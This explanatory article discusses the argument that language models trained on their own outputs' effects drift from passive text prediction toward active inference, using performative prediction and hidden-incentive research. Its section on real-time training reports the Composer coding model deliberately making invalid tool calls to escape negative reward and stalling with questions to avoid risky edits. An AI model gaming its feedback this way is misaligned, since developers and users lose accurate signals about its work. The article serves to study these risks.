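# "Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs": Kulveit and Hadshar's Argument and What Followed

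## What are simulator theory and active inference, and how does the post connect them?

In *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) argued that a language model trained only to predict text tends to change from a passive predictor into an active inference system once its outputs affect what it later learns from. An active inference system reduces its errors both by correcting its model of the world and by changing the world to fit the model. Some neuroscientists describe the brain this way.

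Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher at Charles University in Prague, and Rose Hadshar published the post in April 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum widely read in AI safety. The ideas were mostly Kulveit's, and Hadshar did most of the writing. They worked from a transcript in which Kulveit had led GPT-4 through the reasoning with a chain of prompts. That November, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov published an academic version, *Predictive Minds* (2023). It appeared as a poster titled *Bridging Predictive Minds* at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

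Kulveit leads the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), a small academic team at Charles University supported by a parallel nonprofit. ACS studies systems in which many people and many AIs interact, and *Natural and artificial intelligence*, from the university's Center for Theoretical Study, lists active inference among the group's methods. One ACS project concerns hierarchical agency, the relation between an agent and the smaller agents that compose it, such as a company and its staff. In Filan's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), an interview for the podcast AXRP, Kulveit said that game theory handles agents on the same level well, but that nothing comparable exists for vertical relations, such as that between a cult and the members who lose their agency to it. *Free-Energy Equilibria* (2024), by Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues including Kulveit, builds a game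 theory for agents of limited rationality who act to narrow the gap between what they believe will happen and what they prefer. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) describes a free-energy equilibrium as a joint policy under which every agent minimises its free energy, a quantity defined below.

### Language models as simulators

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In training, the model's loss on each token in the text is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. To produce text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on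 the longer text.

Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, argued that GPT, janus's name for any model trained this way, is a simulator, and that the characters and processes that appear in its text are simulacra. Earlier writers on AI safety had mostly thought in terms of agents that pursue a goal, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions, three types which Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* explains for a general audience. Janus argued that GPT is none of these and has no goal that persists across everything it writes. The right prompt will produce a character who plans and schemes, and another prompt will produce that character's enemy. Janus compared the model to a law of physics, which governs how any situation unfolds, while goals and beliefs belong to the things that unfold under it.

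Janus saw no reason to expect GPT to steer toward text that is easier to predict or to resist being switched off, as one would expect of an agent that valued correct prediction. Janus argued that training gives the model no preferences about consequences, because the model only scores existing text and is never graded on the effects of its own outputs. Kulveit told Filan that he wrote about active inference partly because the simulator view had become popular enough for some people to start basing safety claims on it.

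### Predictive processing and active inference

According to predictive processing, the brain uses a generative model, an internal model of how its observations arise, to predict the next input from each sense. The signal that travels inward from the senses is mainly the prediction error, the difference between the predicted and actual input. Kulveit regards this much as fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists. In the older view in cognitive science, the brain instead takes in signals from the senses and builds them, layer by layer, into something more abstract.

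Active inference, which Karl Friston and others developed, adds that the same machinery also produces action, a claim that meets more disagreement. In Kulveit's example, I predict that I will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds, but I am not holding it yet. I can remove the error by dropping the prediction, or I can keep it and reach for the cup. If I keep it, the brain makes the same kind of inference as in perception. It infers where my muscles are most likely to be, given that I will be holding the cup. Lower levels fill in the detail, down to single muscle fibres. A fibre that receives the prediction "contracted to 0.75" while it is at 0.6 contracts further, which reduces the error. Filan objected that eyes and hands must treat errors differently. Kulveit agreed, but located the difference at the boundary of the system, in what muscles and photoreceptors can physically do.

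The mathematics puts both routes into one quantity, variational free energy:

*F* = E_q[ln *q*(*s*) − ln *p*(*o*, *s*)]

Here *o* is an observation, *s* is the hidden state of the world that caused it, *p*(*o*, *s*) is the generative model's joint probability for the two, and *q*(*s*) is the system's current belief about the state. E_q means an average weighted by that belief. Since *p*(*o*, *s*) equals *p*(*s* | *o*) times *p*(*o*), the expression splits into two parts:

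*F* = −ln *p*(*o*) + E_q[ln *q*(*s*) − ln *p*(*s* | *o*)]

The first part is the surprise, which is large when the model assigned the observation a low probability. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current belief and the belief that Bayes' rule would give. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two beliefs agree, so *F* is never less than surprise and equals it when the system has updated perfectly. Computing surprise directly means summing over every state that might have caused the observation, which is often impossible, but a system can lower *F* using whatever belief it has.

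In a simple example, a system gives a room a prior probability of 0.9 of being warm and 0.1 of being cold. Its thermometer reads "cold" with probability 0.1 if the room is warm and 0.8 if it is cold. When the thermometer reads "cold", and before the system updates its belief, *F* is the average of −ln 0.1 and −ln 0.8 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, or 2.09 nats. The system's model gave a cold reading a total probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17. Exact updating cuts the belief in "warm" to about 0.53 and lowers *F* to −ln 0.17, or 1.77, the minimum that perception alone can reach. If the system instead turns on a heater and the reading becomes "warm", which the model gave a probability of 0.83, *F* with exact updating falls to 0.19.

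Holding a match under the thermometer would have lowered *F* just as much. Filan raised a version of this worry when he asked why someone who predicts a hand holding a cup doesn't simply look at a photograph of one. Kulveit answered that a still picture conflicts with the rest of the person's world model, though experiments in which people come to feel a rubber hand as their own suggest that a good enough illusion can work.

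The example also simplifies how an agent chooses. Before acting, a system has no new reading to put into the formula, so in active inference it picks the action with the lowest *expected* free energy, an average over the observations it might get. LessWrong's reference page *Free Energy Principle* assigns variational free energy to perception and expected free energy to action. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024) used both to model players of strategic games in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, and found that the group as a whole does not necessarily reach its lowest expected free energy.

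### Fixed priors

Nothing in the theory so far makes a system want anything in particular. Kulveit said that an active inference system left to itself would explore a little and then try to make its surroundings more predictable, which is not enough for an animal that has to eat. The standard solution is a fixed prior, a prediction that evidence does not revise and that therefore works like a goal. Kulveit's example is body temperature. Evolution has fixed the brain's prediction of the signals that report it. When the body cools, the brain cannot revise that prediction to match, so the error remains until the animal acts to warm up. One commenter on *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* put this formally, saying that wanting blood at 37 degrees means assigning a high probability to observing it at that temperature.

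In the thermometer example, if the system's belief in "warm" is fixed at 0.9, perception cannot reduce *F* below 2.09 nats. Only a change in the reading can, and it lowers *F* to 0.26.

Kulveit thinks "fixed prior" is a very unfortunate name, because people normally revise their priors. He also supposes that evolution fixed only a few of them and that learning builds the rest on top. For example, someone who has to stay warm learns to expect to be wearing a jacket outdoors in cold weather. This expectation is part prediction and part desire, and it leads them to put the jacket on. Whether a language model has such expectations, and what would produce them, is a separate question.

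### The translation

Kulveit and Hadshar found no deep conceptual difference between a simulator and a generative model. In both theories, a system has a model that can simulate the system's inputs, and it updates that model by something close to Bayesian inference. Their table of equivalents, slightly shortened, is below.

| Simulator theory | Predictive processing |
|---|---|
| Simulator | Generative model |
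| Predictive loss on the training data | Minimisation of prediction error |
| Incentive to work out the "physics" behind the training text | Learning a robust world model |
| Simulacrum | Generative model of oneself, of someone else, or of something else |
| Next token in the training data | Sensory input |

The free energy formula supports the second row. The training loss −ln *p* is the surprise of the next token, and a language model can compute it exactly, so it does not need *F* as a stand-in. The later argument relies more on the row for simulacra, because it lists a model of oneself as one simulacrum among many. Janus accepted the translation in a comment on the post and admitted not having known about active inference or predictive processing when writing *Simulators*.

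Kulveit and colleagues used the translation to explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. They asked readers to imagine that their only sensory input was overheard conversation, which switched without warning every few minutes to different speakers in a different year. A brain in that position would find fantasy worlds as real as current affairs. Human perception is also a guess, but prediction errors from one body in one place constantly correct it. The explanation is plausible, but it came well after people had noticed the falsehoods.

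The two theories differ in three respects, and the post's argument is about what happens as these differences shrink. The largest difference is in how they treat action. Simulator theory assumes that the simulator does not act on the world, while active inference treats perception and action as two ways of reducing the same error. Kulveit and Hadshar argue that a model's text does affect the world, including web pages and readers, and that these effects can feed back into training.

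Brains and language models also differ in when they learn. A brain predicts, acts and learns continuously, and the predictive processing literature makes no fundamental distinction between training and use, only between faster and slower kinds of learning. Language models in 2023 learned in occasional training runs on old data and were then deployed with their weights frozen.

Finally, active inference usually assumes that humans have fixed priors, which have no counterpart in simulator theory. The post covers this difference least, and its main argument does not depend on it, because by Kulveit's account a system without fixed priors would still tend to make its surroundings more predictable.

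Kulveit and Hadshar concluded that pure generative models form a "somewhat unstable subspace" of active inference systems. In their view, a text predictor is an active inference system without the action part, and it tends to acquire that part if its outputs begin to influence its inputs. They added in a footnote that the result need not be a utility-maximising agent, and that the simulator view remains useful.

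### Is the theory itself any good?

The translation is only worth making if active inference explains something. Active inference is based on a more general claim, Friston's free energy principle, that anything that keeps itself intact can be described as minimising free energy. A few weeks before the post appeared, Steven Byrnes argued in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023) that the principle explains very little. Byrnes, who trained as a physicist and writes about the brain and AI, criticises the general principle but does not object to predictive processing as an account of the cortex.

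Byrnes argued that the free energy principle is a tautology, as some of its supporters agree. He didn't consider that a flaw in itself, because Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in physics to conservation laws, is a tautology in the same sense and physicists cannot do without it. But he had yet to find a claim about the brain that was easier to state with the principle than without it. As an example, he asked what happens if a thermostat's spring sticks a little, or if two thermostats must both trip before the heater comes on. These questions are easy for someone who thinks of the thermostat as a feedback controller, but hard for someone who thinks of it as "predicting" a constant temperature. The second view also stretches the word "predict" to cover both a metal coil and a weather-forecasting supercomputer.

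Roman Leventov's *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) answered these points in order. Leventov, who commented on drafts of Kulveit and Hadshar's post and later co-wrote *Predictive Minds*, defended the principle as a general vocabulary for agents whose design nobody knows in advance. He wrote that control theory suits machines that engineers have designed part by part, but suits brains and large neural networks much less well because they are grown and trained. He also cited an experiment, designed using active inference, in which neurons in a dish learned within minutes to play a version of the video game Pong when given structured feedback on the effects of their activity. This shows that the theory can suggest a good experiment, but not that the theory is needed to explain the result.

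Leventov also conceded that the literature obscures the gap between the free energy principle and active inference, which he preferred to call "inspired by" the principle. Active inference adds assumptions, chiefly that a system holds beliefs about the future and chooses its actions based on them. He called it "doomed" as a general theory of agency because most minds cannot fit all their beliefs into one coherent Bayesian whole, though he thought it could stay useful, as Newtonian mechanics has. The added assumptions can be false, which helps defend active inference against the charge of tautology. Someone also has to show that these assumptions hold for language models before concluding from the free energy principle that such a model will come to act on its predictions.

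Byrnes's objection about learning is the most relevant to the post. A learner can correct a failed prediction using what actually happened, but a failed action doesn't reveal which action would have worked, so the learner has to find out by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning. Changing the model and changing the world therefore need at least partly different algorithms, even if one equation covers both. Leventov replied that the two are coupled inside one system and that it makes sense to study them together. That is fair, but the system still needs some process that improves its actions, and next-token training was designed only to improve predictions.

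In December 2024 Byrnes added that people can want something without expecting it, or the reverse. Kulveit had touched on this earlier that year in the interview with Filan. He said that if wishes and forecasts share machinery, people should be prone to wishful thinking, and he believes this accounts for many of the biases psychologists have catalogued. This explanation covers cases where people confuse what they want with what they expect, but it does less to explain dread, where someone fully expects an outcome and works against it.

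Kulveit himself has reservations about the theory. He told Filan that he was unsure whether Friston went too far in extending it to all living things, described many of the original papers as horribly presented, and compared the state of the mathematics to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when nobody was certain which formulations were equivalent. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) lists technical problems in the original formulation and unacknowledged differences between it and later versions. The theory attracts Kulveit because it might lead to something like a physics of intelligent systems, which he thinks would help AI safety more than a collection of rules of thumb.

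Readers can follow the argument without settling any of this. Kulveit and Hadshar wrote that those who dislike the terminology can think of an ordinary feedback loop that, once closed, becomes a control loop between the model's picture of the world and the world outside. This is the language Byrnes recommends. In these terms, the argument depends on whether a model's outputs come back to it in training and on what training does with them. Kulveit and Hadshar pointed out that whether the outputs come back is a fact about the model's surroundings, so inspecting the model cannot reveal it.

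## How can a text predictor act on the world, and has the loop closed?

Kulveit and Hadshar were much surer of some parts of their argument than of others, and in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* they stated their confidence in three of them. The argument runs as follows:

1. A language model is a generative model of text, and training reduces its prediction error. This is the translation into active inference.
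2. The model's outputs change the world of text from which its inputs come, so they count as actions. Kulveit and Hadshar were "confident" of this and thought it "borderline obvious".
3. In 2023 the action loop was open, because developers trained models only from time to time and on old data. Developers had good reasons to close it, such as keeping models up to date. Here Kulveit and Hadshar were "moderately confident".
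4. As the loop becomes faster or carries more information, models will become more self-aware, and their beliefs will increasingly pull the world toward them. Kulveit and Hadshar called this part "speculative".
5. A pure text predictor is therefore an unstable special case of an active inference system, and tends to become a full one once the loop closes.

The translation and the conclusion have no such label. The conclusion depends on step 4, so it can't be any more certain than "speculative".

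### What "want" means in the title

The "want" in Kulveit and Hadshar's title describes where the whole system tends to go, as when people say that water wants to run downhill. They wrote that nothing in the argument requires the model to be an agent or to have intentions. In their example, a model finds a very good way to explain a mathematical formula. Many people learn the explanation from their chats, and it spreads into papers and blogs without the model trying to spread it. The next model trains on those texts, and if it contains the same computation, that computation now predicts the text well and training strengthens it. Whether training really favours such computations is a harder question than the example suggests.

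Kulveit later put more weight on agency. Kulveit and colleagues expected a closed loop to make models "more agentic". In the interview with Filan, Kulveit said that the more information flows through the loop, the more one would describe the result as an agent. This is consistent with the post, where agency may result from the process but plays no part in starting it.

### How outputs reach the world

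The post opens with an image adapted from Plato. Humans sit in a cave and know the world only by its shadows, while GPT sits in a second cave, further from daylight, and knows the world only by overhearing the humans. Anything GPT does has to reach the world through that conversation. The post and the later paper list several ways in which this happens:

- Web pages include text that a model wrote.
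- People ask a model for a plan and carry it out.
- Other software acts on a model's output. The post's example is Auto-GPT, an early program that had a language model execute plans.
- People learn a concept or a turn of phrase from a model and use it elsewhere.
- Heavy use in education leads many people to think with the same set of concepts.

One conversation changes very little, so Kulveit and colleagues call each token a "micro-action" and consider the combined effect of many. They also describe the outputs using the formalism of active inference, which separates a system from its surroundings by a boundary called a Markov blanket. The surroundings affect the system through its sensory states, and the system affects the surroundings through its action states. For a language model, the outputs are the action states, and the public text that ends up in training data supplies the sensory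 states. Kulveit and colleagues follow Simon McGregor in distinguishing having a tangible body from interacting physically with some part of the universe. On this view, a language model can act without a body because it still has that physical interaction.

Machine-learning researchers had already studied some of these effects, including feedback loops that amplify bias and "performative prediction", in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts. A traffic forecast is performative if drivers hear it and take another road. Nobody would call the forecast an agent, though, so step 2 alone doesn't show that a predictor is one. For the argument to go further, the effects have to feed back to the predictor, and some process has to adjust it in response.

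### Three routes back into training

Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways in which the effects of a deployed model could enter later training, which they listed from the loosest loop to the tightest:

1. Developers train the next model on data that includes the current model's outputs, for example because people published them on the web and nobody filtered them out.
2. Developers collect conversations between users and a model, and use them to fine-tune (train further) later versions of the same model.
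3. The model learns continuously while in use, with its outputs and the users' responses serving directly as the training signal.

Kulveit and Hadshar call a loop tighter if it takes less time, if each version of the model keeps more of the previous version's weights, and if the interaction makes up more of the training data. In 2023, a new generation of a model took about a year.

A model's influence on its successor depends partly on how much of the successor's training data it wrote. Suppose people use a phrase in 10% of their texts on a subject and the model uses it in 30% of its own. If the model wrote 5% of the texts on that subject in the next training set, the phrase appears in 11% of them overall, which would have little effect on the successor. If the model wrote half of them, the phrase appears in 20%.

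In the first route, the model that acts is never the model that learns. Kulveit and colleagues therefore add the condition that successive models must be similar and capable enough to identify with one another. They take this from Roman Leventov, who proposed treating a lineage of models, such as the successive versions of GPT, as one agent. In Leventov's account, the internet serves as the lineage's memory. A new model learns from the web what its predecessors did and what people expect of its successors. It repeats those expectations in its answers, and users post some of these answers online, where later models find them.

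A cycle of a year may still be fast enough to matter. Leventov compared it with the time that governments and research communities take to respond to something new, which is often half a year or more. One commenter on the post suspected that the usual idea of an agent is "time-chauvinist", since most organisms close their loops in about a second. Kulveit agreed that people more readily see intentions in processes that run at roughly their own speed.

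One problem with the lineage idea is that text from one lineage also reaches others. Kulveit told Filan that models from other companies often identified themselves as ChatGPT, which he attributed to the amount of text online about and from ChatGPT. If so, those models were observing the effects of another system's actions. For a lineage to act on itself in Leventov's sense, its own text has to stand out from its competitors' output.

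### Is the loop already closed?

Filan doubted that the loop was open. A model reads the tokens it has written when it predicts the next one, and Filan asked why this didn't already count as acting and perceiving.

A commenter on the post had raised the same objection the year before. In the commenter's example, a model is writing a history of human tools while an outside process keeps inserting unlikely words. After each insertion, the model steers the text back toward something plausible. If the inserted words all relate to bronze, it writes about the Bronze Age. The commenter conceded that a model differs from an animal because it writes directly into what it observes, while an animal changes the world and then observes the change. But a model can also ask the user a question, and then the answer comes from outside.

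Kulveit accepted most of this. He told Filan that the loop does close while the model runs, but by default it doesn't feed into how the model is updated, so it resembles a short-term memory that is never stored. Listing the loops separately resolves most of the disagreement.

| Loop | What comes back to the model | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Within a conversation | Its own tokens, the user's replies, search results | The context |
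| Between conversations | Notes saved from earlier conversations | The context |
| Within post-training | The results of its actions in a training environment, and a reward | The weights |
| From deployment to training | Users' responses and conversations, published text | The weights of a later version or a successor |

Filan and the commenter were talking about the first row, and Kulveit about the last. The post was less strict than Kulveit's later reply. It listed live internet access, as a kind of fast memory, among the ways to close the loop. Seven months later, the paper counted three things as only a "minimal version" of a closed loop: web search, learning from examples in the prompt, and training environments in which a model's actions affect its reward. Its reason was that none of these carries the effects of deployment into later training.

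The second row has grown since then. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when Claude seems to remember a user, it is looking up stored chat information in a separate database, much as it would open an attachment. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that such memories do the same job as the summaries a model writes when its context is nearly full. In both cases the model compresses what it knows for a future instance that must continue the work. Frontier labs already optimise for this, so the second row is less separate from training than the table suggests. Writing a note doesn't change the model's weights, but training has shaped how the model writes notes, based on how useful they are to whoever reads them next.

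Post-training has moved further still. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the company that makes the Cursor code editor, explains that developers train coding models like the company's own Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, built to resemble real ones as closely as possible. A model's commands have consequences in these environments, and training adjusts its weights according to the results. Kulveit's reply to Filan therefore fits a coding agent less well than it fits a model that has only learned to predict text. The reply still holds for the world outside the simulation, because nothing a model does in a simulated environment reaches a user or a web page.

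Kulveit also offered a "super speculative" guess that a model that spends most of its training only perceiving may struggle to acquire deep models of cause and effect, or to learn them well afterwards. He pointed out that a model which invents an expert then reads the invention as though it had come from outside. The coding agents of 2026 are evidence against the strong form of this guess, because they can run commands, read the results and correct their own mistakes even though their developers add action only after training on text prediction.

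### The three routes in late 2026

The loop was already slightly closed through the first route in 2024. Kulveit described it then as very slow and imprecise, and as existing simply because new models trained on text that contained conversations with older ones. It is hard to establish how strong this feedback is now, even with a good estimate of how much new web text comes from AI. The argument depends on the share of the filtered training data that came from a particular model or its predecessors, and developers seldom publish enough about their training data to work that out.

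The second route runs in batches. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a cycle in which a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic might collect feedback, fine-tune a new version, evaluate it and then release it. Because each version starts from existing weights, this is a tighter loop than the first route. But the companies reveal little about how often they update their models, so outsiders can't tell how long the loop takes. A company might also use only ratings as feedback, rather than the text of whole conversations, and ratings would give the next version much less information about what its predecessor had done.

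The third route exists in at least one product, Composer, and is the best evidence for step 3 of the argument. Jackson and colleagues release a version of the model to users, collect billions of tokens from their sessions, turn the users' responses into reward signals and adjust all the model's weights. They then test that the new version is no worse and release it. This takes about five hours, compared with the year or so that Kulveit and colleagues gave in 2023 for a new generation. In a comparison using Composer 1.5, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

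These gains are modest, and the failures are more informative about the loop. At first, the engineers discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request for an action such as reading a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because this let it avoid a negative reward. At another point, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The rate of edits would have dropped steeply if the engineers had not noticed and changed the reward. In both cases, training selected outputs for their effect on the feedback Composer received, which is possible only in a closed loop.

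By the paper's definition of tightness, Composer does very well on time and on shared weights, but worse on the share of the data, because most of its training still takes place in simulation or on existing text. Kulveit and Hadshar also expected the effect even in a system that only learns to predict, and they described a drive to change the world that arises "without intentional effort to make the models more agent-like". Cursor's engineers did make that effort. They reward Composer for pleasing its users, and unsurprisingly it acts on its surroundings to get the reward. Composer confirms that developers would close the loop, but it provides little evidence about what a closed loop does to a pure predictor.

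Composer is also an exception. Transformer reports that developers freeze a frontier model's weights once they deploy it, and that enough updates, even from well-meaning users, would probably make it forget its original training. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, similarly explains that after years of work, researchers haven't made continual learning robust enough for today's large language models. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* uses "continual learning" more loosely, for any deployed system that turns its own experience into a lasting improvement, whether through memory, revised instructions or new weights. Only new weights would count as Kulveit and colleagues' third route.

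Some researchers think forgetting can be solved. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. They also argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. If they are right, developers have a further reason to close the loop, because no training set, however large, would stay good enough.

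### Does the interaction need a purpose?

Some of the people who developed active inference do not accept that language models are nearly examples of it. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr, Karl Friston and colleagues agree that brains and generative AI both rely on generative models, but argue that they acquire those models differently. An organism has to control what happens to its body, so its model has to capture the sensory consequences of its own actions. It can also test its best guesses by intervening in the world. Pezzulo and his colleagues consider this essential to genuine understanding, and say that it gives organisms "a sense of mattering" on which later knowledge builds.

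Kulveit and colleagues replied that passivity is a matter of degree. They argued that language models already act through their text, and that a tighter loop between the models' actions and observations might remove most of their passivity. This is a good answer to the part of the objection about testing predictions, because Composer's predictions about what users want are tested on real users several times a day, and some turn out to be wrong.

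Feedback does less to explain how outcomes could matter to a model. An animal that misjudges its food supply goes hungry, but none of the three routes gives a model anything comparable at stake. *Predictive Minds* concentrates on feedback and says much less about where a model's purposes would come from. Kulveit agreed with Filan that text prediction alone provides no real equivalent of fixed priors, and said that later training tries to fix some of the model's beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. The developer still chooses those beliefs. *The Missing Reward* (2025) calls the inability to form, evaluate and adapt one's own objectives a "grounded-agency gap", and argues that the gap persists even in proposed systems that learn mainly from experience. It proposes putting a language model inside an active inference system, where the language model supplies the picture of the world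 and free energy minimisation supplies the motivation.

By 2026 the objection had become more cautious. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) still describes the training of current AI as largely passive, meaning that someone other than the learner selects the data. Action usually comes late and takes up much less time than the initial training. Robots that combine vision, language and movement often learn language first and then connect the senses to it, whereas children learn about cups by handling them before they learn the word "fragile". But animals also start with some structure. The grid cells that help a rat track its position can show organised activity before it has explored anywhere, and movement then aligns that activity with the world.

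But in the same 2026 paper, Pezzulo and his co-authors leave open whether any of this is necessary. They write that nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are fundamental and which are accidents of evolution, and that active and passive learners may form similar representations of some things, such as space. This view is closer to Kulveit's than the one in *Generating meaning* was, but it concerns what a system can learn about the world and doesn't settle whether the system would have any reason to act on it.

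## Would such a model push the world toward its predictions?

*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* predicted that as the loop tightens, models' beliefs will increasingly "pull" the world in their direction. Kulveit and Hadshar argued that training could then favor computations that reduce prediction error by changing the text, as in their example of the formula explanation that spreads through users to the next model. Kulveit and colleagues later made the stronger claim that models would end up "emergently learning to change the world" to match their predictions.

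For the example to work, a pattern only has to spread and a later model has to learn it. The stronger claim holds only if training rewards a model for its effects on the world, which ordinary text prediction does not do.

### Why text prediction gives no credit for influence

As janus had pointed out in *Simulators*, training rewards a model for fitting text, not for influencing it. A model therefore gets no reward for making next year's text easier to predict.

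Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put this difference into mathematics. They write *D*(θ) for the data that the world produces when a model with parameters θ is in use, and ℓ(*z*; θ) for the model's loss on an example *z*. Retraining then solves

θ_next = argmin_θ E_{*z*∼*D*(θ_now)}[ℓ(*z*; θ)]

The current model has already shaped the data, and the new model only has to fit them. A model chosen for its effects as well would solve

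θ_best = argmin_θ E_{*z*∼*D*(θ)}[ℓ(*z*; θ)]

where changing θ also changes the data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model, and *performatively optimal* if it solves the second problem.

They illustrate the gap with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, with numbers chosen for this example, that the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and that each 10-point increase in the forecast raises the true chance by one point. Repeated retraining settles on a forecast of 72.2%, which matches the coin's true chance of heads. But the forecast with the lowest squared error is 75%, even though the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. The exaggerated forecast is further from the true chance, but it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. The next retraining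 would replace it with 72.5%, which fits the resulting data better.

Retraining doesn't always reach a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a single bowl) and the data respond only mildly to the model. The losses of large neural networks don't have that shape, though the survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reports that retraining has reached stable points with neural networks too. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously converge to stability. But stability doesn't show that a model has made its world predictable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods that look for stable points end at the model with the highest loss on the data it produces.

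*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, which janus posted in July 2023, applies the objection to language models. It grants that GPT looks ahead in some ways. Predicting a chess move involves working out the replies, and training also shapes the computation at each token to be useful for later ones, sometimes making the next prediction less accurate. But pretraining on human text is "consequence-blind", because the text does not depend on what the model does.

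Caspar Oesterheld gave a toy case in a comment, in which a model predicts two items in order. Whenever the first is 0, the second is also 0, but when the first is 1, the second is hard to predict. A model rewarded for easily predicted sequences would predict 0 too often for the first item. Ordinary training creates no such pressure, because it supplies the true first item before it scores the second prediction.

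The 2023 post concedes that consequence-blindness no longer fully holds once models train on text that models wrote or influenced, but it does not settle what follows from this. The objection still holds at least in part, because even if a predecessor wrote half of the training text, the successor only fits text that already exists.

### Self-fulfilling predictions and hidden incentives

A predictor can still make self-fulfilling predictions. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski told a story about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine whose forecasts people act on. If the machine keeps learning from the outcomes, it can drift toward forecasts that come true because it made them, even though its learning algorithm never searches for such forecasts. If it also learns to anticipate this drift, it may go straight to the forecasts the drift would lead to. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always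 About Self-Awareness* adds that the machine can approach a self-fulfilling forecast without knowing that it is part of the world it models. This can happen when it models a world containing a predictor, which in turn models a world with a predictor in it. More than one forecast about the same event may be self-fulfilling, and accuracy alone doesn't favour one over another. For example, a widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can cause a run on it, while a forecast that it will survive can keep depositors calm.

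Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested when a learning algorithm starts to exploit its influence over the data it sees later. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the score, and *hidden* if the algorithm still would not learn that behaviour. In one test, a model guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if its guess for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other will be exactly zero next time. Plain gradient descent passed by ignoring this opportunity, but population-based training often failed. This method trains many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, so a model that has made its later guesses easier is more likely to survive.

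Failure also occurred without selection among models. In another test, an agent trained with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the current reward and raised the next one. The algorithm counted only the current reward, so the agent should have learned to defect, but in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so its cooperative moves tended to follow earlier cooperation, when rewards were high, and the algorithm overestimated the value of cooperating. Something similar might happen to a model whose training data are correlated with its own behaviour, though the test wasn't designed with language models in mind.

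Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also made it change users' interests and the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only among models that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker models could not exploit the chance to influence users. The simulation was built so that articles changed users, so it doesn't show how strong such effects are in real life. Rotating the models through copies of the environment, so that none benefits from its own influence, largely fixed the problem in the small tests but failed in the recommender.

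These results limit the objection. It holds while a model learns to predict text, but developers also select among models by comparing versions of a product on real users and keeping the better one. Training for the Composer coding model goes further and rewards the model directly for users' responses.

A 2023 post from the same project, *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, proposed running the prisoner's dilemma test on language models. A model that cooperated might just be imitating people who plan ahead, so the post suggested fine-tuning the model on the game with reward only for the current move. It would be more worrying if the model still cooperated after that, but a capable model might recognise the test from the published paper.

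### How a pattern can spread without an incentive

The formula example needs no reward for influence, and an invented case shows how large the effect of spreading alone can be. Suppose people use phrasing A 40% of the time and phrasing B otherwise. A model predicts A with a probability of 0.9 and uses it 90% of the time in its own text. If the model writes 30% of new text, A's share of that text rises to 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 55%. The model's average loss was −0.4 ln 0.9 − 0.6 ln 0.1 = 1.42 nats on the old text. On the new text, the same model's loss is −0.55 ln 0.9 − 0.45 ln 0.1 = 1.09 nats, because the text has moved closer to its predictions.

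A model that matched the human 40% would not have changed A's share, because its text would contain the same mix as everyone else's. A model therefore shifts the share only if it is biased, meaning that it writes differently from people. Good text prediction tends to remove that bias. A successor trained only on the new text would learn to use A 55% of the time. If people stay at 40%, A's share then falls to 44.5% in the next round and 41.4% in the one after, and continues toward 40%.

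The pull lasts only if something restores the bias in each new model or people change their habits. If both happen, the effect can grow much larger. For example, if each new model returns to using A 90% of the time and people drift even slightly toward the mix they read, they will keep drifting until they also use A 90% of the time.

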